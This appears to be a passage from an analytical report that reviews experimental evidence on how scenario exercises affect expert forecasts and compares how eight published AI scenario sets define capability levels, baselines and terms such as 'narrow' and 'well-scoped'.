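Overall confidence hardly moved, although 55% of the individual answers changed at the transport department and almost 70% at the port. The agencies needed everyone's advice, so there was no control group, and nobody can tell how many answers would have changed without the exercise. People who answer on a seven-point scale twice within a week may well pick a neighbouring point the second time.

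The direction of the changes is better evidence. At the port, the experts answered again after the morning session, when they had worked with only one scenario. Among changed answers about investments that were useful in the expert's scenario, 63% had become more favourable, compared with 47% of all changed answers. For investments that were wasteful in the scenario, 69% had become less favourable, compared with 53% overall. The measure is slightly circular, because the same experts' votes decided which investments counted as useful. Still, the scenarios were assigned at random, and the experts' advice about the real future shifted to suit the one they received. The same would probably happen at a ministry that worked through only one scenario.

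Experts who had been completely certain changed only a little over a third of their answers, partly because an answer at the top of the scale can only go down.

In the third workshop, the experts moved towards strategies that left more options open. But the 351 pairs of answers came from only 27 people, and the statistical test treated every pair as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The afternoon discussion had also taught participants to look for investments that were useful in every scenario, so some may have given the answer they thought the organisers wanted.

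### When every outcome becomes likelier

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies political forecasting, tested whether people could still assign sensible probabilities after a scenario exercise, which none of the experiments above did. According to the economics website Econlib (2006), he had experts imagine a wide range of scenarios for the break-up of Canada and for the Japanese economy. Their probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100% before the exercise, but afterwards the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%. The experts also became less accurate, because they raised their estimates for events that did not happen.

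Tetlock distinguishes "hedgehogs", who rely on one big theory, from open-minded "foxes", who are usually better forecasters. In this exercise, the foxes who specialised in the topic did worst. Hedgehogs scoffed at the odder scenarios, which protected them from the error.

Tetlock's explanation is that vivid details make it "increasingly taxing to keep all the other logical possibilities in focus". Suppose an expert divides 100% among four outcomes for AI in 2030, exactly one of which must happen. She then studies a story about each. While she considers an outcome, its story leads her to double that outcome's weight and leave the other three unchanged. If she first gave a stall 15%, its weight becomes 30 against 85 for the other three, so its probability rises to 30/115, or 26%.

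| Outcome | Before | Weight against the rest | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | 15% | 30 to 85 | 26% |
| Progress slows | 30% | 60 to 70 | 46% |
| Progress continues | 40% | 80 to 60 | 57% |
| Progress accelerates | 15% | 30 to 85 | 26% |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **155%** |

The doubling is invented, but it shows that the total can be badly wrong even when no single estimate looks absurd. Dividing every figure by 1.55 would bring the expert's estimates within about three percentage points of her original answers, but this correction works only if all four stories were equally gripping.

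If she had read only the story about acceleration, she would have raised the probability of that outcome to 26% and left 74% for everything else. Those figures add up to 100%, so she would have had no sign that anything was wrong. A single detailed story can therefore inflate a probability without producing the totals above 100% that Tetlock found.

### Imagining an event

People don't need to study a whole scenario for this to happen. Before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked people to imagine either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning, and they became more inclined to predict the victory they had imagined. In 1985, Steven Sherman and colleagues found a limit to the effect by asking people to imagine having an invented disease. Imagining it made people think they were more likely to catch it if the symptoms were easy to picture, but less likely if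 the symptoms were vague. An AI scenario might likewise make a cyberattack seem more probable and a gradual loss of human influence less probable, because the attack is easier to picture.

In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran two randomised experiments in which people imagined a policy future in their own lives. Participants described their circumstances to an AI system, which wrote the start of a story and suggested continuations as they typed. One experiment, with 1,007 people, was about a long wait for a medical specialist after cuts to science funding. The other, with 894, was about a cyberattack on satellites. In each experiment, one control group read an expert-written story on a related subject, and another used the same system to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity.

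| Effect of writing about one's own life, in standard deviations | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, compared with reading | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Closeness, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy support, compared with reading | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy support, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

"Closeness" is how near a risk feels to one's own life. If the answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.38 means that the average writer felt closer to the risk than about 65% of the readers. The effects were generally larger among people who knew little about the subject. But people can feel close to a risk and still misjudge its probability, and more support for spending on satellite security is an improvement only if people had supported it too little before.

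### Forty-five minutes of training

Tetlock also helped test scenario training against real events. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned about 1,600 forecasters to scenario training, probability training or no training. Scenario training taught them to generate new futures and consider more possibilities, but warned them against probabilities that add up to more than 100%. Probability training taught them to look at how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates. Each type of training took about 45 minutes.

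The forecasters then predicted events such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. In the first year, scenario training produced better forecasts than no training, and probability training produced the best. The table covers questions that stayed open for at least a month, and averages the results for people who worked alone, people who worked alone but saw others' forecasts, and teams. The squared-error scores run from 0 (perfect) to 2.

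| When people made the forecast | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Middle two weeks | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Last week | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.24 |

Scenario training cut the error by about 9% in the first week and by only 1% to 2% later. Probability training cut it by more than 10% throughout. Perhaps considering more possibilities helps most before much news has arrived. The researchers dropped scenario training in the second year and kept probability training.

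This is the strongest evidence for scenario methods, because it has random assignment, a control group and real outcomes. But the questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, whereas most AI scenarios concern events years ahead. Unlike most scenario workshops, the course also warned against the error Tetlock had found. The gains are similar to those in *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016), where less than an hour of training against common biases improved accuracy by 6% to 11% over four years of tournaments.

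### Why the results differ

Stories may have affected Schoemaker's students and Tetlock's experts in the same way, by leading them to give more weight to outcomes they had neglected. This helps people whose ranges are too narrow but harms those whose probabilities were already sensible, which would explain why open-minded specialists suffered most. An exercise can therefore widen participants' ranges as intended and still make their probability estimates worse.

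*Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, a summary of a paper from RAND and Metaculus, recommends combining scenarios with crowd forecasting. Scenarios help policymakers imagine abrupt changes and rehearse difficult choices, and a crowd of forecasters supplies the probabilities. Forecasters who have just spent a day working through the scenarios may give inflated estimates, so organisers could use different people for the two tasks or collect the probabilities before anyone reads a scenario.

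Adding scenarios can offset one bias but worsen another. Phadnis's experts leaned towards the one scenario they had studied, and seeing the others gave them alternatives to compare it with. But each extra scenario also gives participants another probability to overestimate. If each scenario doubles an outcome's weight, as in the example above, the probabilities of two equally likely outcomes will add up to 133%, and those of ten will add up to 182%. Using several scenarios is safer for choosing a plan that works in different futures, but anyone who also wants probabilities should have participants divide 100% among the outcomes.

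Whether people write the scenarios themselves probably matters too. The transport experts received finished scenarios, whereas Tetlock's experts had to imagine their own, and specialists had the most material to work with. The experiments by Ashkinaze and colleagues support this explanation, since people who helped to write a story felt closer to the risk than people who read one. However, the two groups' stories also differed in whose life they were about, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of writing.

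### The missing trial for AI

The closest study about AI examined a talk rather than a scenario exercise. In March 2026, Nate Soares of MIRI spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote, and answered questions and counterarguments. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared the answers 89 audience members gave before and after the event. On average, respondents put the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similar loss of power, if companies develop it largely unimpeded, at 50.5% before and 56.9% after. Their average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale.

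There was no control group, the audience had chosen to come, and the speaker was one of the researchers. The results still make an interesting comparison with Tetlock's. Of the 15 people who knew a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. Experts may have little reason to change their estimates after hearing familiar arguments, but they can persuade themselves when they invent scenarios. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) also surveyed AI experts' views on AI safety twice, but they did a reading in between rather than a scenario exercise.

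No one seems to have published a study with a comparison group that measures participants' views before and after an AI scenario or tabletop exercise. The workshops in Boston and Ottawa produced opinions about AI and policy but did not measure whether anyone's judgement had improved.

A simple version of the trial would let everyone take part in the workshop. The organisers of each workshop would pick half the participants at random to fill in a questionnaire on arrival, as the control group, and the rest would fill in the same questionnaire at the end. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations requires about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)²/0.3² = 174 people in each group. The AI Futures Project has run its game more than 30 times with 8 to 14 players, so it could have had about 165 people in each group by now.

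This design can't separate the effect of the scenarios from the effect of spending a day thinking about AI. A fuller trial would randomly assign groups of officials to a scenario set, a single detailed story or a factual briefing of the same length. Because members of a group influence one another, it would need more participants than a trial that assigned people individually. If 5% of the variation in answers lies between groups, a trial with groups of ten would need 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45 times as many participants, or about 250 for each of the three conditions.

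Before and after the exercise, every participant would give separate probabilities for a full list of mutually exclusive outcomes, so that the researchers could spot totals above 100%. Participants would also give 80% ranges for figures that will be known within a year, such as the task length of the best AI system or the share of firms that use AI. They would then choose between policy plans, and judges who did not know which group each participant was in would assess the reasons given. Participants should answer again after six months, because by then they may have forgotten the stories but kept the inflated probabilities.

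## Whether scenarios from different sets can be compared

A government might want to combine the OECD's descriptions of AI with the appliedAI Institute's probabilities and the British stories about society. That works only if the scenarios describe the same future, and similar names don't guarantee that they do. In *Stalled Progress*, a scenario from the World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026), AI keeps improving, but prosperity stalls because too few workers have the skills to use it. In the OECD's *Progress Stalls*, AI itself stops improving, and workers' skills are not specified.

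### Eight sets side by side

The baseline in this table is the date from which a set measures progress.

| Set | Subject | Describes | Baseline | Scenarios | Exclusive? | Likelihoods | Units | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 2030 | Capability | 2030 | October 2024 | 3 | Three levels, with gaps | None | Share of well-scoped tasks | Economists' workshop |
| Centre for Future Generations | Capability, companies, states | Mid-2025 to about 2030 | April 2025 | 5, with 10 endings | Selected paths, with gaps | None | Nine yes-or-no factors | Experts' comments on drafts |
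| LEAP | Capability | End of 2030 | Mid-2025 | 3 | Yes, by closest match | Expected votes | Jobs of stated length and cost | Panel vote due in 2030 |
| OECD | Capability | 2030 | Late 2024 for scores, October 2025 for text | 4, with 8 variants | Broad classes, with gaps | None | Nine indicators, task lengths | Interviews, expert review |
| World Economic Forum | AI progress, workers' skills | 2030 | 2025 | 4 | Four cells of a grid | None | Arrows for eight indicators | Talks with company strategists |
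| Ottawa workshop | Capability, control, number of developers | 2030 | 2026 | 5 | Five of 30 combinations | None | Levels described in words | Officials' workshop |
| UK, second set | Capability and five other factors | 2030 | June 2026 | 5 | No | None | Scores from 1 to 5 | Workshops, peer review |
| appliedAI | Speed of progress | Next 36 months | August 2026, then updated | 3 | Yes, by closest match | 5%, 50%, 45% | Test scores and other signals | Monitoring by staff |

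Most of the sets describe 2030, but they are harder to compare because their baselines are almost two years apart. Slow progress from August 2026 leads to much stronger AI by 2030 than slow progress from October 2024.

### Matching the slowest scenarios

| Scenario | The best AI at the end |
|---|---|
| OECD, *Progress Stalls* | Much like that of 2025, with a software task length of 4.6 hours |
| Centre for Future Generations, *Plateau*, ending A | A little better than the story's systems of 2026 |
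| LEAP, slow progress | Does about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours |
| appliedAI, *Plateau* | Marginally better than in August 2026 |
| OECD, *Progress Slows* | A useful assistant, with a software task length of about 58 hours |
| UK, *Slow Burn* | Substantially better than in June 2026; writes nearly all code |

*Progress Stalls* matches ending A of the Centre for Future Generations' *Plateau*. In both, AI agents lose track of long tasks, bigger training runs stop bringing worthwhile improvements, and existing systems continue to spread. Ending B doesn't match *Progress Stalls* because progress restarts in it. The two sets shared contributors, so they did not reach this agreement independently.

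The appliedAI Institute's *Plateau* shares little with the OECD's *Progress Stalls* except the idea of a standstill. When the institute published its 5% probability for *Plateau*, AI had already passed the ceiling for software in *Progress Stalls*. A ministry that applied the 5% to *Progress Stalls* would be assigning it to a future that, for software, could now happen only if AI got worse. *Plateau* has a similar problem, because AI has already passed its marker on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2.

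*Slow Burn* can't match *Progress Stalls* either, since even GO-Science's lowest capability score describes AI well beyond that of 2026. *Progress Slows* is a much closer match. In both it and *Slow Burn*, AI deals with people and services on a user's behalf, keeps a fairly steady persona and has a basic understanding of the people it meets. The wording is so similar that GO-Science probably drew on the OECD's text. The match is weaker for software, where *Slow Burn* has AI outperforming experts.

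LEAP's slow scenario is the hardest to place because Murphy and colleagues describe it in two ways. In their summary it is a plateau at "close-to-current levels", which sounds like *Progress Stalls*. In their list of questions its AI is a capable assistant, which sounds like *Progress Slows*. The scenario's full text, which Bouchard reproduces, allows a rough estimate of task length. If AI can do half of all eight-hour jobs, its task length at 50% success is about eight hours, which is 0.8 doublings above *Progress Stalls* and almost three below *Progress Slows*. But the scenario's robots are further along than those in *Progress Slows*, which are mostly limited to laboratories and warehouses, because they load dishwashers in some homes. No single OECD scenario fits both the task length and the robots.

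The same method works better for LEAP's moderate scenario, in which AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days (40 hours). If "almost all" means 90%, and AI's success declines with task length as it did for GPT-5, the 50% task length is 40 × 9^(1/0.83), or about 560 hours. This is close to the 585 hours of the OECD's *Progress Continues*. If "almost all" means 95%, the 50% task length is about 1,400 hours. Freelance jobs are also messier than test tasks, so LEAP's scenario probably requires somewhat more capability than these figures suggest.

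Applying the probability of one set's fastest scenario to another's can also mislead. The OECD's *Progress Accelerates* requires AI that equals people in most or all cognitive abilities, whereas in appliedAI's *Accelerated Pace* such systems only become possible. The institute's 45% for *Accelerated Pace* therefore includes futures that fall short of the OECD's scenario, so the probability of *Progress Accelerates* should be lower.

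### Where "narrow" and "well-scoped" change their meaning

| Set | Wording | What the word describes | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 2030 | "Narrow" systems that beat people at 95% of "well-scoped" tasks | Systems; tasks | The middle one |
| OECD | A "narrow tool" | Gains confined to a few areas | Variant of *Progress Stalls* |
| OECD | "Well-scoped" tasks of hours or days | Tasks | *Progress Slows* |
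| LEAP | "Well-scoped" tasks of an hour or less | Tasks around the home | Slow |
| UK | "Well-scoped" tasks of any length | Tasks | *Slow Burn*, *Open Frontier* |
| Centre for Future Generations | "Narrow applications" | Products | *Plateau* |
| appliedAI | "Narrow, tool-like assistance" | How people use AI | *Plateau* |

LEAP and GO-Science both write that AI performs "on par with a competent human assistant" at well-scoped tasks. They also share a phrase about factory robots, so GO-Science seems to have used LEAP's text as well. But GO-Science omits LEAP's restriction to tasks that take a person an hour or less. The omission may have been deliberate, since *Slow Burn* has stronger AI, but GO-Science sets no other limit. Its wording could therefore describe an assistant who is reliable for an hour or one who is reliable for a week, and an office manager would delegate very different work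 to each.

The sets also measure AI against different standards. In Threshold 2030, AI outperforms people at well-scoped tasks, while in LEAP and GO-Science it only does as well as a competent assistant.

Hobbs and colleagues broaden the meaning of "clearly scoped" within a single set of scenarios. AI performs short, "clearly scoped" tasks in *Progress Stalls* and longer ones in *Progress Slows*, but in *Progress Continues* it fills "clearly scoped roles". Someone whose role is to manage a supplier's account, for example, must also deal with complaints and delays that nobody defined beforehand.

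"Narrow" is even less reliable as a guide to capability. An accounting product is a narrow application, but the model behind it may also be able to write poetry. In the Centre's *Plateau*, developers adapt general models to particular languages and communities, so "narrow" mostly describes the products rather than the models. A regulator who gave the word its Threshold 2030 meaning there would expect the wrong kind of system.

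### When the starting point moves

If a scenario writer had written "AI stays as it is today" on four different dates, the phrase would have meant a different level of AI capability each time, as measured by the length of software tasks that AI could complete with a 50% success rate.

| Date of writing | What "as it is today" means |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | 4 minutes |
| August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
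| February 2026 | 12 hours |
| November 2026 | About 40 hours |

METR changed its tests along the way, so the exact growth is uncertain, but the last figure is 600 times the first.

The appliedAI projections are especially prone to this drift because the institute keeps updating them and always looks 36 months ahead. It uses a task-length doubling time of seven months, which gives 5.1 doublings in 36 months. At that rate, *Plateau* in an August 2029 edition would mean AI with a task length 35 times that in the 2026 edition. If the probability of *Plateau* then rose from 5% to 10%, readers could not tell whether the institute had become more sceptical about AI, because the two figures would refer to different events.

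The meaning of a numerical score can also change between editions. The capability score of GO-Science's workforce scenario fell from 4 to 3 between the two editions, even though the later one describes more capable AI. The 2023 scenario had only narrow systems, while its successor, *Transformation Economy*, has AI that can do most of what a remote worker does. GO-Science had moved the whole scale upwards, which may explain the lower score.

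Keeping a scenario's text fixed avoids this problem. In 2025 LEAP described a scenario of rapid progress, and in 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute could ask its panel when that scenario would happen. Fixed scenarios age, and a "slow" one may become a description of the past, but readers can see that this has happened.

### The OECD scenarios in the International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence for governments, includes the four main scenarios, adopted in collaboration with the OECD. It keeps their names, historical parallels and most of their technical causes. *Progress Continues* therefore describes the same future in the report as in the original publication, which is rare among these sets.

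The shorter version omits much of what made the scenarios precise, although it refers readers to the full paper. It leaves out the indicator scores and all eight variants. It keeps the task lengths for *Progress Stalls* ("hours") and *Progress Continues* ("a month"), but drops the one for *Progress Slows* ("hours or days") and the requirement that tasks be well-scoped.

The review changes the meaning of the OECD paper's stall scenario by leaving out two possible causes, government policy and public caution. It mentions only diminishing returns, scarce inputs, falling investment and a lack of breakthroughs. A minister who read only the review would not learn that regulation could also cause a stall.

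The review also likens the AI of *Progress Accelerates* to "human-level remote workers", but GO-Science uses remote workers to describe its middle level, where progress continues. A reader who matched the two sets by this comparison would pair the British middle level with the OECD's top one. The two levels where progress continues do match, since both publications have AI completing month-long projects there.

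A second comparison involving the same chapter of the review can also mislead. The review says that if the seven-month doubling trend holds, AI will complete software projects lasting days by the end of the decade, whereas *Progress Continues* has AI completing month-long tasks in 2030. Both projections assume the same rate of progress but start from different task lengths and success rates. The review starts from 30-minute tasks at 80% success, and the OECD from 137-minute tasks at 50%. After eight doublings, these become 128 and 585 hours, or 16 and 73 eight-hour days.

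### Two axes that resist matching

The World Economic Forum built its four scenarios from the pace of AI progress and the share of workers who are ready for it.

| | Workers widely ready | Few workers ready |
|---|---|---|
| **Exponential AI progress** | *Supercharged Progress* | *The Age of Displacement* |
| **Incremental AI progress** | *Co-Pilot Economy* | *Stalled Progress* |

Scenarios within the set can be compared well. *Supercharged Progress* and *The Age of Displacement* start from the same pace of AI progress but differ in workers' skills, so a company can see what training might achieve. This comparison is cleaner than those the British pairs allow.

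Matching the scenarios with another set is much harder. The OECD's *Progress Continues* assumes a constant doubling time, which means exponential growth, but the Forum uses "exponential" for breakthroughs at "breakneck speed", which sounds more like the OECD's *Progress Accelerates*. Yet in the Forum's *Supercharged Progress*, AGI has come closer without clearly arriving, so the AI there may be weaker than the OECD's.

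The Forum's figures don't show whether its scenarios can be compared with those from other sets. It measures AI capability by the average score of the top five models on MMMU, a test that combines images and text from university subjects. That average is already 84.2 out of 100, so it can rise by at most 15.8 points, however fast AI improves. The other axis is workers' AI skills, for which the Forum notes that no standard global measure exists. Its table shows only the direction in which each indicator might move, so an upward arrow from 5% unemployment could mean either 6% or 25%.

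*Supercharged Progress* does include a figure for investment, with more than $1.3 trillion of capital spending on AI between 2025 and 2030. But the OECD paper cites a projection that five American companies would make capital investments of $736 billion in 2025 and 2026 alone. At that rate, they would spend $2.2 trillion by the end of 2030. If only about 60% of that went to AI, it would reach the Forum's figure, so we can't use the figure to distinguish exponential progress from a steady course.

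The World Economic Forum's *Here are four ways AI and talent trends could reshape jobs* adds that an AI bubble bursts in *Co-Pilot Economy*. The British scenario *Slow Burn* has a similar market correction and also has slow AI progress, but its organisations limit what they let AI do, and the economy gains little. In *Co-Pilot Economy*, people and AI work in teams across most industries, so its society is more like that of another British scenario, *Augmented Growth*. Researchers therefore need to describe capability and society separately to compare such futures.

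### How climate researchers did it

Researchers who study floods, harvests or energy need to know that their results refer to the same future climate. For this they rely partly on five stories called the shared socioeconomic pathways. The Centre for Future Generations names them as one of the examples it followed for its own scenario set, because they combine global stories with modelled figures.

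Each pathway describes how population, the economy and politics might develop to 2100 without new climate policy. In one, countries move towards sustainable growth, and in another they split into rival regions. The pathways differ in how hard it would be to cut emissions and to adapt to a warmer climate.

Separately, researchers chose several levels of radiative forcing, the change since pre-industrial times in the balance between the energy the Earth absorbs and the energy it sends back to space. They express it in watts per square metre. Each level has a matching path of emissions and greenhouse gas concentrations.

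A grid combines the pathways with the forcing levels. The label "SSP2-4.5" stands for the second pathway, a middle-of-the-road society, with a forcing of 4.5 watts per square metre in 2100. To fill a cell, modellers work out which climate policies would bring that society to that level. Some cells stay empty. For example, modellers found no way in their models to get the society of rival regions down to 2.6. The grid lets a researcher vary either the society or the forcing level while holding the other fixed.

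AI researchers could copy this separation. They might make a grid of twelve cells by combining the OECD's four capability levels with three societies: one where states agree on standards and people supervise AI, one where two companies dominate, and one where anyone can download the best models. The British set has no scenario in which AI is very powerful but few organisations use it. In a grid, that cell would be empty, and the builders would have to explain whether the scenario was impossible or they just hadn't written it. To fill a cell, they would also have to say what investment and regulation could bring that society to that level of AI by 2030, which would show the links between capability and society that the Boston workshop left out.

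However, AI has no common unit like the watt. Climate modellers can convert methane and carbon dioxide into the same unit and add them, and societies with the same forcing get roughly the same global warming. The OECD developed its indicators because no systematic framework gave policymakers a comprehensive, usable measure of AI's capabilities. But the indicators only rank systems, and two systems with the same total could have opposite effects on a care home. Task length is a quantity rather than a rank, but it covers one kind of work, and a model's figure can change when METR revises its method.

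Scenarios defined by a physical unit can still be misunderstood. Many climate studies called the 8.5 level "business as usual", although its designers meant it as a high-end case.

Sarma and colleagues want independent institutions to examine influential AI forecasting models as critically as others examine climate models, by challenging their assumptions, publishing how results change with the inputs, and comparing predictions with events. Common units would not make experts agree, because definitions explain only part of their disagreement. Some comparisons also work without common units. For example, nobody can convert a date for machines that outperform people at every task into a date for the full automation of labour, but we can still compare the direction in which the two forecasts move. Between two expert surveys, the median date for the first moved 13 years earlier, and the date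 for the second moved 48 years earlier.

### The least a set must state

The failed matches above suggest what builders should publish with every scenario:

- The date of the baseline and a measured example of the AI that existed then. "Better than GPT-5 in August 2025" keeps its meaning, whereas "better than today" does not.
- The date by which AI has the abilities described. GO-Science's *Augmented Growth* has them "by 2030" and *Transformation Economy* "from 2029 onwards", so companies in the second may have had longer to replace staff.
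- Whether the abilities are those of the best systems or of the systems most people use.
- For each important ability, the kind of task, its length in working hours, the success rate, the people AI is compared with, and the cost.
- Digital and physical abilities separately, since LEAP's slow scenario matches different OECD scenarios on each.
- Assumptions about society separately from those about AI, including anything left open.
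- Whether two scenarios could both come true, how to choose the closest one, and exactly what event any probability refers to.
- A version number, with older versions still available.

None of the eight sets states all of this, though LEAP and the OECD come closest on capability. A builder who prefers to describe the pace of progress can measure it against a fixed period in the past. In one pilot study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI forecasting experts gave a 20% chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had between 2018 and 2024, and superforecasters gave 8%. People may still disagree about how much progress AI made in those six years.

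A shared list of tasks could partly replace the missing unit. The builders of each set would mark which of perhaps 40 tasks AI can do in each scenario, at a stated cost and success rate. The list might include reconciling a small company's accounts, running a three-month software project and helping a frail person out of bed. Two scenarios that agreed on 38 of the tasks would be a good match even if their names differed, and the other two tasks would show where they differ.
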